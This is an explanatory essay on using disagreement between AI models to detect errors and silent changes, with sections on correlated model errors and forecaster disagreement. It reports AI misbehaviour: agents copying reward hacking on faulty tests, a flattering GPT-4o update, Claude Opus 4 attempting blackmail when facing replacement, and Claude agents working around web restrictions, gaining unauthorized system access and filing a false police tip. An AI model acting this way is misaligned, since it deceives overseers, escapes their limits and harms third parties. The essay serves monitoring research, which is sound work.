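| Disagreement rate | 7.6% | 6.4% |

At 5,000 claims a week, the deployed model's errors rise from 250 to 1,000 while disagreements fall from 380 to 320. If the error rate rises less, a smaller increase in correlation is enough to keep disagreement from rising. For example, if the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, disagreement stays at 7.6% when the correlation goes from 0.2 to 0.58.

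### When a shift raises the correlation

Suppose a fraud ring starts forging repair invoices, and both models have learned to accept invoices of that kind. The forged claims make up 10% of the traffic, and both models pay all of them. The other 90% is unchanged. Each model's error rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, but disagreement falls from 7.6% to 6.8% because the models never differ on a forged claim. The error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.72.

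Now suppose that the new 10% are claims for damaged solar panels, and that each model gets half of them right, independently of the other. The error rate rises to only 9.5%, but disagreement rises to 11.8%. The alarm goes off for this shift but not for the previous one, which was more harmful.

The difference is that the two models share a reason to be wrong about the forged invoices. They might have learned the same misconception from similar training data, or both might be reading the same faulty input. For example, the failed database join that filled activity counts with zeros would have misled any second model that read those counts.

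Very hard inputs produce little disagreement even when the models' errors have no common cause. If two models independently err with probability $q$ on some type of claim, they disagree on $2q(1-q)$ of those claims. That is 50% when $q$ is 50%, but only 18% when $q$ is 90%.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers used disagreement as an alarm long before language models existed. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control and turned the signals red if the results differed. Engineers justified such designs by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently.

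Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

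Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. A program from California failed on all 323 cases where one from Virginia failed. Comparing the two would have revealed the Virginia program's failures only when their wrong outputs differed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points on a straight line can form an angle. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

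The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The result shows that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee separate errors, though it doesn't show that comparing programs is useless.

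### Shared errors in language models

Developers of language models are less isolated from one another than those students were, since they train on overlapping text and use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They examined 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another, called Helm. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for guessing. On the other leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

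Matching wrong answers matter for monitoring because two wrong answers that differ still count as a disagreement. If $a$ is the share of joint errors on which the answers match, the formula becomes

$$D = 2p - (1+a)S.$$

On a two-way decision, $a$ is always 1. If $a$ were 0.6, the change in the table above would raise disagreement from 8.1% to 13.1% instead of lowering it. A monitor is therefore less likely to miss a shift when questions have several possible answers, unless the shift leads both models to the same wrong answer.

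Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes models err alike. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. An operator who replaces both models with more accurate ones may therefore find that disagreement reveals a smaller share of the remaining errors.

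Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure they call CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

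CAPA normally uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. It equals $r$ if it uses only their final answers, the task has two options, and the models are equally accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, so shared mistakes were more common among the better models, even when different companies had built them.

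Those models are now old, but two studies from 2026 confirm that newer models' errors are also correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

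In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. In a smaller pool of 15 models on a mixture of tasks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail at once, so an operator who runs several reference models has to measure this directly.

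Forecasting seems to give an even higher figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from different, earlier research, though, and forecasting inflates such correlations because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

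None of these results shows that models have become more alike over time. *The One-Word Census* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It measures how unusual 105 models' one-word answers are when they are asked to name, for instance, a language, a dance or a colour. Within the product lines of six major providers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. When the analysis separated small models from flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. The questions also have no wrong answers, so the study measures conformity and provides only indirect evidence about error. The evidence that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that models become more alike from one release to the next.

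### Hard questions or common mistakes?

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which might also explain much of the correlation between language models' errors. Zinner (2026) makes the strongest case for this in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, which looks like a lot of shared error. After Zinner fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, close to zero.

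A small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families when ten models answered 1,500 new questions. Zinner also grouped the models by which questions they failed and compared these groups with the models' developers. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, the match was 0.012 on the old questions and −0.071 on the new ones.

A small independent group published this report on its own website, and others can't redo every analysis from the raw answers with the released files. Only about 4% of possible model pairs shared enough questions to be compared. The report's conclusion also conflicts with two of the other studies. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained just 7% of the gap between the nine models' joint accuracy and what independent voters would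 have achieved, or 14% when the items were divided more finely.

The conflict probably arises partly because Kohli and Zinner define "difficulty" differently. For Kohli, an item is difficult if human annotators disagree about it. Zinner's statistical model estimates difficulty from the language models' own answers, so a question is difficult if many models get it wrong, for whatever reason. By this definition the forged invoices are extremely difficult claims, and adjusting for difficulty would remove the correlation that hides them from the insurer. Zinner acknowledges that a residual correlation near zero does not prove independence.

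For monitoring, the cause of shared errors matters less than how those errors change when the inputs shift. If Zinner is right that models of similar ability err almost independently on questions of a given difficulty, a moderate increase in difficulty should still raise disagreement, as with the solar panels. Disagreement would fail as a warning mainly on inputs that nearly every model gets wrong.

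Zinner also tested the effect of misleading several models at once. A severe conflict between instructions multiplied joint failures by 4.3 (95% interval 3.4 to 5.9). Giving models the same wrong evidence modestly increased joint failures in an older panel, but the results for a newer panel were also consistent with no change. The instruction conflict was deliberately extreme, so the test shows that a shared input can make models fail together, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

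### A habit that spreads between agents

Models can also start to fail alike because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

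When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated.

In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

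Vaid measured cheating, not disagreement, but we can calculate disagreement from the share of agents that cheat. If a share $c$ of agents cheats, two agents picked at random behave differently with probability $2c(1-c)$.

| Share of agents that cheat | Two random agents differ | An agent differs from a reference that never cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 11% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |
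| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 94% | 11% | 94% |

Disagreement rises while the habit is spreading, peaks when half the agents have picked it up, and then falls as the rest follow. An operator who checks only at the start and the end would see 8% and then 11%, and might think little had changed. In a team where almost every agent switches within one round, the peak could pass between two measurements. Disagreement in Vaid's networks was still rising when they reached 30%. Neighbours would also differ less often than random pairs, since cheating clustered around agents that had already cheated.

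The last column shows the remedy, which is a reference model that doesn't take up the habit and so keeps disagreeing as the habit spreads. One of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, might have worked as the reference, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even a copy of the cheating model could work if it ran alone. With a cheating rate of 7%, and assuming it cheats independently of the team, it would differ from the team's agents about 10% of the time at the start and 88% at the end.

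A reference kept away from its teammates can still share their bad habits. Vaid found that telling agents, in one sentence of their instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat without seeing anyone else's work. A reference given the same sentence would share much of this tendency to cheat.

The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. If disagreement rises and then falls, a habit could therefore have either died out or spread to most agents, and the operator has to look at what the agents are doing to tell which.

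### Choosing a reference model

Models from different developers may still make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models from five families on judging whether statements were true. The judgements were read with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

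The reason lies in the general version of the formula, for models with different error rates:

$$S = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Lower correlation shrinks only the second term. A weaker reference model increases both $p_2$ and the first term, which can cancel the benefit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both models in the least correlated pair accepted the same false statement 12.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the best pair.

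Models with different names can also behave almost identically. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

A better approach is to run each candidate on past inputs with known answers, then count how many of the deployed model's errors the candidate exposes by disagreeing and how many disagreements come from its own mistakes. Suppose the insurer's model errs on 5% of claims and there are two candidates.

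| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's error rate | 4% | 15% |
| Both models wrong | 3% | 2% |
| Error correlation | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Deployed model's errors exposed | 2% of claims | 3% of claims |
| Candidate's own errors | 1% of claims | 13% of claims |
| Disagreement rate | 3% | 16% |

Candidate B's errors are much less correlated with the deployed model's, so B exposes more of that model's mistakes. But if the deployed model starts to get another 1% of claims wrong, and neither candidate makes those mistakes, disagreement with A rises by about four standard errors on 5,000 claims, and disagreement with B by about two. B is better for finding individual mistakes, if someone can check 800 claims a week. A gives a clearer weekly series for errors it doesn't share, but it would miss more of the deployed model's mistakes because it shares more of them.

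The accuracy of the better model also limits how many errors can stay hidden, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. Gorbett and Jana leave open how best to select a reference model, but suggest that comparing the models' internal representations might help.

The comparison should cover each type of request separately, because the correlation between models' errors varies so much from pair to pair. Among Kohli's nine models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 tasks. The scores of a group of weaker models rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90.

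It also makes sense to give the reference model separate instructions, memory and sources where the task allows it, since an error in a shared input can mislead both models. Separate inputs are no substitute for a different model, though. Zinner predicted that changing the source of evidence would reduce joint failures more than changing the model and its setup, but two tests contradicted this.

Past data can't show whether the chosen pair will share the errors that the next shift causes. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. The operator gives both models two opposite statements, such as "the policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared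 errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. The check would miss the forged invoices, because both models would consistently call those claims sound.

To catch errors of that kind, someone has to investigate a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. In the example at the start of this section, the models would be wrong on about 4 of 300 sampled claims in the first month and about 54 in the second, so even a small sample would reveal the change. The insurer can then run other candidate models on the same 300 claims to see which models would have disagreed.

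## Could disagreement reveal misbehaviour as well as mistakes?

An AI agent can reach the right answer in an unacceptable way. Suppose the insurer lets an agent check repair bills on garages' websites. One site requires a login, and the agent gets in by reusing another customer's access link. It then correctly decides to pay the claim. This changes neither the agent's error rate nor how often its decisions differ from a reference model's.

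Misbehaviour here means conduct the developer did not intend, such as flattering users, cheating on a task or working around a restriction. A model can misbehave while its answers stay accurate, so an operator trying to detect misbehaviour by comparing models has to compare something other than final answers.

### Why the link to error doesn't carry over

If a question has a single right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one is wrong. Questions of conduct rarely have a single right answer. If one model answers a bereaved customer warmly and another briefly, neither has misbehaved. The proof that disagreement equals error under calibration also applies only when there are right answers, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

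The logic does apply if the operator asks a yes-or-no question about conduct, such as whether the agent used a login that wasn't its own. If two agents differ on that, exactly one of them did it. But an operator with a program that can recognize the act could count how often the deployed agent does it, without a second model.

A second model can still help show whether the first model has changed or its traffic has. If customers start seeking compliments, an unchanged second model will probably flatter them more too. The comparison can also show that the first model's behaviour has changed in a way nobody thought to measure.

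### What to compare instead

Refusals are the easiest to compare, because a model usually either answers a request or declines it. For tone, an operator can send the same requests to the old and new versions of a model and ask a judge model which reply flatters the customer more. If nothing has changed, the judge should pick each version about half the time. If it picks the new version in 60% of 500 comparisons, that is more than four standard errors above half. This test also shows the direction of the change, whereas an ordinary disagreement rate would rise whether the new version flattered customers more or less.

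Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as searching a website, running a command or submitting a form. Comparing two complete runs of the same task isn't very informative, because once the agents take different steps, they see different pages and face different choices. If two agents had a 5% chance of diverging at each step, 64% of their runs would diverge within 20 steps, even if neither agent did anything wrong.

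It's better to compare the two models' next actions from the same point. The operator gives the reference model the agent's record up to a certain step, including the instructions, earlier actions and their results. The reference model proposes a next action, which nobody carries out, and a program compares it with what the agent did. The program should compare kinds of action, such as "submit the form" or "stop and ask", because differently worded commands can do the same thing.

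The weakness of this method is that the reference model reads the agent's earlier steps. If the agent has already worked around one restriction, the reference model may treat workarounds as normal, much as Vaid's agents copied cheating they had seen. The comparison is therefore likely to work best on the agent's first workaround.

Whether disagreement rises also depends on which models have changed.

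| What happens | Disagreement with a saved earlier version | Disagreement with another developer's current model |
|---|---|---|
| An update or serving fault changes one model | Should rise | Should rise |
| Similar training changes all current models | Should rise | May stay flat |
| One agent does something rare | Average hardly moves | Average hardly moves |

These are predictions. No published study appears to have tested them on live misbehaviour, but several documented incidents allow a rough check.

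### An update that flattered users

According to OpenAI, some expert testers warned that the flattering version of GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly before its release in April 2025. The company hadn't explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and none of its release tests measured it. It released the model anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. One suspected cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial used the same kind of rating, so it may have had the same bias.

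OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, before starting the rollback. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions.

OpenAI still had the old version, so it could have run both on the same requests before the release. The replies would almost certainly have differed, but that alone would have been a poor warning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and disagreement with the previous version would presumably have risen after each one. A useful comparison would have shown that the new replies were more flattering. A judge could have measured this if someone had thought to ask about flattery. Otherwise,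 someone could have read the pairs of replies that differed most.

Even then, OpenAI might have released the update, since it had already overruled its testers. After the release, a comparison could have revealed the problem only days sooner, because users and staff identified it within days.

### Faults on some of the servers

The faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 harmed the quality of its answers more than its conduct, but they are a good test of whether comparing models can detect a change in one of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. A compiler bug sometimes corrupted the step that selects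 the most likely next tokens.

Users noticed the faults first and began to complain in early August. The complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic started to investigate only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. McAllister adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

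The routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak on 31 August. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, and the disagreement rate is $d_1$ on those requests and $d_0$ on the rest, the overall rate rises by

$$f(d_1 - d_0).$$

If a reference model normally disagreed with Claude on 6% of requests, and on 16% of those that reached the wrong servers, the initial fault would have raised the overall rate by 0.08 percentage points. Anthropic would have had to compare about 800,000 requests for that rise to equal three standard errors. At the peak, the rise would have been 1.6 points, and 2,000 requests would have been enough. With a sample of a few thousand requests, the rise in the overall rate might therefore not have been detectable until the end of August, when the company was already investigating.

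Splitting the comparison by server would probably have worked much better. Anthropic runs the same models on three types of chip and aims for equivalent results on all of them, so it could send the same request to two groups of servers and compare the answers. With the assumed figures, disagreement on the affected servers would rise by the full 10 points, or about nine standard errors with only 500 requests. A program could make the comparison without any engineer reading the conversations. Splitting the results by user would also have helped, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

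The disagreement rates in this reconstruction are invented. The compiler bug would have been harder to catch because it came and went unpredictably. Anthropic's own remedy was to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Tests for unannounced changes

A customer who rents a model can't split results by server, but can test whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by comparing two samples of text, one from the rented service and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date.

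Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the service. Let $k$ count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

This calculation corrects for self-disagreement in the same way as a comparison of two language models on live traffic, except that it counts matches instead of differences. If the service runs the same model, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. The customer can judge whether a result is too large to be chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recomputing it each time.

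The test used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, it caught a median of 77.4% of the changes the researchers made on purpose, such as compressing the model or adding a watermark to its text. The researchers then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published models, and some were as far from the original as a different model would have been.

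Different answers weren't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. Two services could both fail almost every problem, but in different ways.

Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked 189 hosted models by prompting them with the letter "x", compared their method with the one from *Model Equality Testing* on small artificial changes to five open models. Their method had an AUROC (the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one) of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the earlier method. It is also about 1,000 times cheaper to run, but it requires a service that returns probabilities, and it can't show what has changed.

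*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* removes the need for probabilities by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of the leading token is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two tokens' scores inside the model, ignoring all other tokens. In a tie, $\delta$ is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises $\delta$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so one of the two answers practically disappears.

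Five such prompts, with three answers to each, gave an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2 a year. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of these, in which requests for one Mistral model went to a different, larger model. The researchers found no border inputs for about a fifth of the services they searched, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

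Operators have to find border inputs separately for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary-language prompts for every model. It accumulates evidence with e-values, statistics that average no more than 1 if nothing has changed, so an operator can check for a change after every batch of answers without the repeated checks causing extra false alarms.

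*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test from *Model Equality Testing* to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used.

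The Claude Code complaints of 2026 show another gap. All three causes lay in products built around the model, and Anthropic found that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, wasn't affected. Any of these tests run through the API would presumably have found no change, even though the users' complaints were right. Anthropic employees who used the product also missed all three problems, according to InfoQ (2026). To detect such changes, an operator has to compare complete products, with the same instructions, settings and memory that users get.

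### Habits that models share

Tests for silent changes compare a model's behaviour with its past behaviour, so they can't reveal a habit it has always had. Comparing it with another developer's model may not reveal the habit either, because both models may share it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model attempted blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios in a simulated company. In these scenarios, the model faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with each other. Models from other developers showed similar patterns.

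Disagreement would be low if models misbehaved in nearly all scenarios, as it would be if cheating had spread to nearly every agent. Two models that each misbehaved independently in 96% of scenarios would disagree as often as two that each did so in 4%.

A saved older model would help only if it predates the habit. Otherwise the operator needs a fixed standard, such as a set of written rules. A person or a judge model can then check a sample of the agent's actions against that standard, including actions on which the models agree.

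### One agent, one bad act

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The site had marked it as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

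Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, obtained data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

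Anthropic found most of these incidents in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and later widened. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how far they would have moved an average.

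Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth dated from January 2026 but was discovered only in August, because the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Even if a reference model had objected to all four cases and nothing else, the disagreement rate across those 481 million transcripts would have risen by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

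An operator therefore has to flag individual actions, which can produce many false alarms. A reference model that objected to 1% of harmless transcripts would flag 4.8 million of them to find four harmful ones. Anthropic's search had a similar problem. Its first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed.

It makes sense to limit the comparison to steps that could do harm, such as submitting a form, running a command on someone else's server or using a password. Just before Claude sent the tip, a program could have given the record to another model and asked what it would do next. If that model had stopped, the program could have held the form until a person had reviewed it. Unlike a review of old transcripts, this check could have stopped the tip from being sent.

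We don't know whether another model would have stopped. Other Claude models may also tend to persist, and Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models in September. Researchers could find out by replaying records of known incidents to several models, along with many ordinary records to measure false alarms.

A second model may also be unnecessary for acts that a developer already knows about. Rijo writes that, according to Anthropic, its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the October report. But Anthropic presumably built the tools with those cases in mind. Comparing models would be more valuable for acts that nobody has thought to prohibit.

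### When a model suspects a test

An hourly message containing only the letter "x" doesn't look like a customer's question, and fixed sets of test prompts can be recognizable too. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will be a poor guide to its conduct with customers. Comparing models on live requests avoids this problem because the requests are real. It also covers situations that a test's designers didn't foresee.

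The reference model has to receive the request in the same form as the deployed model does. If its instructions mention that it is there to check another model, it may behave more carefully than it would when deployed, and the two could disagree even if they would behave the same way given the same instructions.

In the four cybersecurity incidents, a false belief about testing may have had the opposite effect. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it attacked real systems while trying to solve the exercise. A reference model with the same instructions would have had the same reason to think the attack was harmless, so it might well have proposed the same step.

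Correcting the false statement might not have been enough. When Anthropic changed the record of one incident to make the systems look less like a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 recognized a higher chance of real harm but still chose to attack them. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It has published that record, so other researchers can check whether other developers' models would have stopped where Claude continued.

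## What do economic and financial warning indicators show?

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, has collected forecasts for the American economy for more than 50 years. Researchers can use these forecasts to check whether human forecasters disagreed more before recessions, much as the insurer hopes its two claims models will disagree more before costly mistakes.

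Kakar (2021), in *Does a wider distribution of forecasts predict negative GDP growth?*, reports that between 1968 and 2019 the average forecast made a year ahead never predicted a fall in output, although output fell in 26 quarters. One explanation is that falsely predicting a recession hurts a forecaster's reputation more than missing one. Forecasters who expect a downturn may therefore lower their growth forecasts only a little, which widens the spread while the average stays positive.

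### Before the recession or during it?

Suppose every forecaster expects either 3% growth or a 1% fall. If 5% of them are pessimists, the average forecast is 2.8% and the standard deviation is about 0.9 points. If the pessimists' share rises to 20%, the average falls only to 2.2%, but the standard deviation nearly doubles to 1.6 points. The standard deviation peaks when half the forecasters are pessimists and then falls as the rest become pessimists too, so the signal is strongest while opinion is changing. Disagreement between agents likewise peaks when half of them have learned to cheat.

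Bürgi and Sinclair (2020), in *What Does Forecaster Disagreement Tell Us about the State of the Economy?*, derive from a simple model that disagreement rises both before and during recessions. They test this with a dynamic probit model, which estimates the probability of a recession and takes into account whether the economy was already in one. In a basic version,

$$P(R_t = 1) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta D_{t-h} + \gamma R_{t-h}),$$

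where $R_t$ is 1 if the economy is in recession in quarter $t$ and 0 otherwise, $D_{t-h}$ is forecasters' disagreement $h$ quarters earlier, and $\Phi$ converts the sum into a probability. If $\beta$ is positive, more disagreement now means a higher chance of recession later.

Bürgi and Sinclair fitted their model to data up to the end of 1987 and used it to predict later quarters, then repeated this with data up to the end of 1995. Disagreement about GDP growth helped to predict recessions in both cases. Adding the average forecast to disagreement made no difference to the results. In an earlier paper, *What Do We Lose When We Average Expectations?* (2016), Bürgi found that disagreement in a Bloomberg survey also improved recession predictions.

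This is the best evidence that disagreement can precede a downturn, but it rests on only the three recessions the United States had between 1985 and 2017. The test was also retrospective, so knowledge of how those recessions unfolded could have influenced the choice of disagreement as an indicator. The pattern was weaker for unemployment forecasts, and disagreement about inflation didn't follow the business cycle at all.

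Kakar found that the usefulness of forecast spread as a warning depended on the forecast horizon. When the standard deviation of forecasts was one point higher, the probability of negative growth was 9 percentage points higher in the current quarter and 5.7 points higher a year ahead. But after Kakar controlled for whether the average forecast was negative, the spread had no additional predictive value at short horizons, because forecasters could already see the downturn and were predicting it. A year ahead, when the average forecast was never negative, the spread still had some predictive value. Kakar fitted these relationships to past data and didn't test them on later quarters.

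Other studies show that disagreement is higher during recessions, but they don't settle whether it rises beforehand. *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) used monthly forecasts from October 1989 to October 2006, typically from 15 to 35 forecasters per country. It measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This gap was about 40% wider in recessions for real variables such as output, investment and unemployment. It was 44% wider for GDP growth alone and about 20% wider for inflation. These figures compare recession months with all other months, so a rise just before a recession would be counted in the non-recession months. The paper does cite an earlier German study that found high disagreement before recessions as well as during them.

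They also had to remove a false pattern from the data. The survey asks about calendar years, so raw disagreement shrinks as the year goes on and less of it remains uncertain, then jumps when a new year begins. They blended the forecasts for the current and next year to approximate a constant 12-month horizon. Disagreement also changed for reasons unrelated to recessions. Disagreement about inflation was about 25% lower after 1998 than before, so a threshold fixed in 1990 would have been far too high ten years later. It was also lower in countries with independent central banks.

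*Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Doelp, 2023) shows that forecasters' disagreement about American GDP growth jumped in recessions but also outside them, especially in the 1980s, so a spike does not always signal a recession.

Doelp also examined whether forecasters should still be trusted when they disagree, comparing them with a simple benchmark that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's alone. Across nine economic variables, 56 of 144 tests showed that earlier disagreement affected which forecast was more accurate. In almost all of those 56, the forecasters became more accurate relative to the benchmark as disagreement rose. For GDP growth, only one of 16 tests showed an effect. Because the tests measure relative accuracy, both may have become less accurate, the benchmark more so. For an insurer whose models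 start to disagree, switching to a simple fallback rule therefore may not reduce errors.

A coincident signal can still be useful if official confirmation comes late. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. An insurer that waits months for labels faces a similar delay.

### When people agree that things are bad

Consumers behave almost in the opposite way to professional forecasters. Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2025), in *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, used a monthly survey in which American households say whether business conditions are better, worse or about the same. If $b$ is the percentage who answer "better" and $w$ the percentage who answer "worse", their measure for each question is

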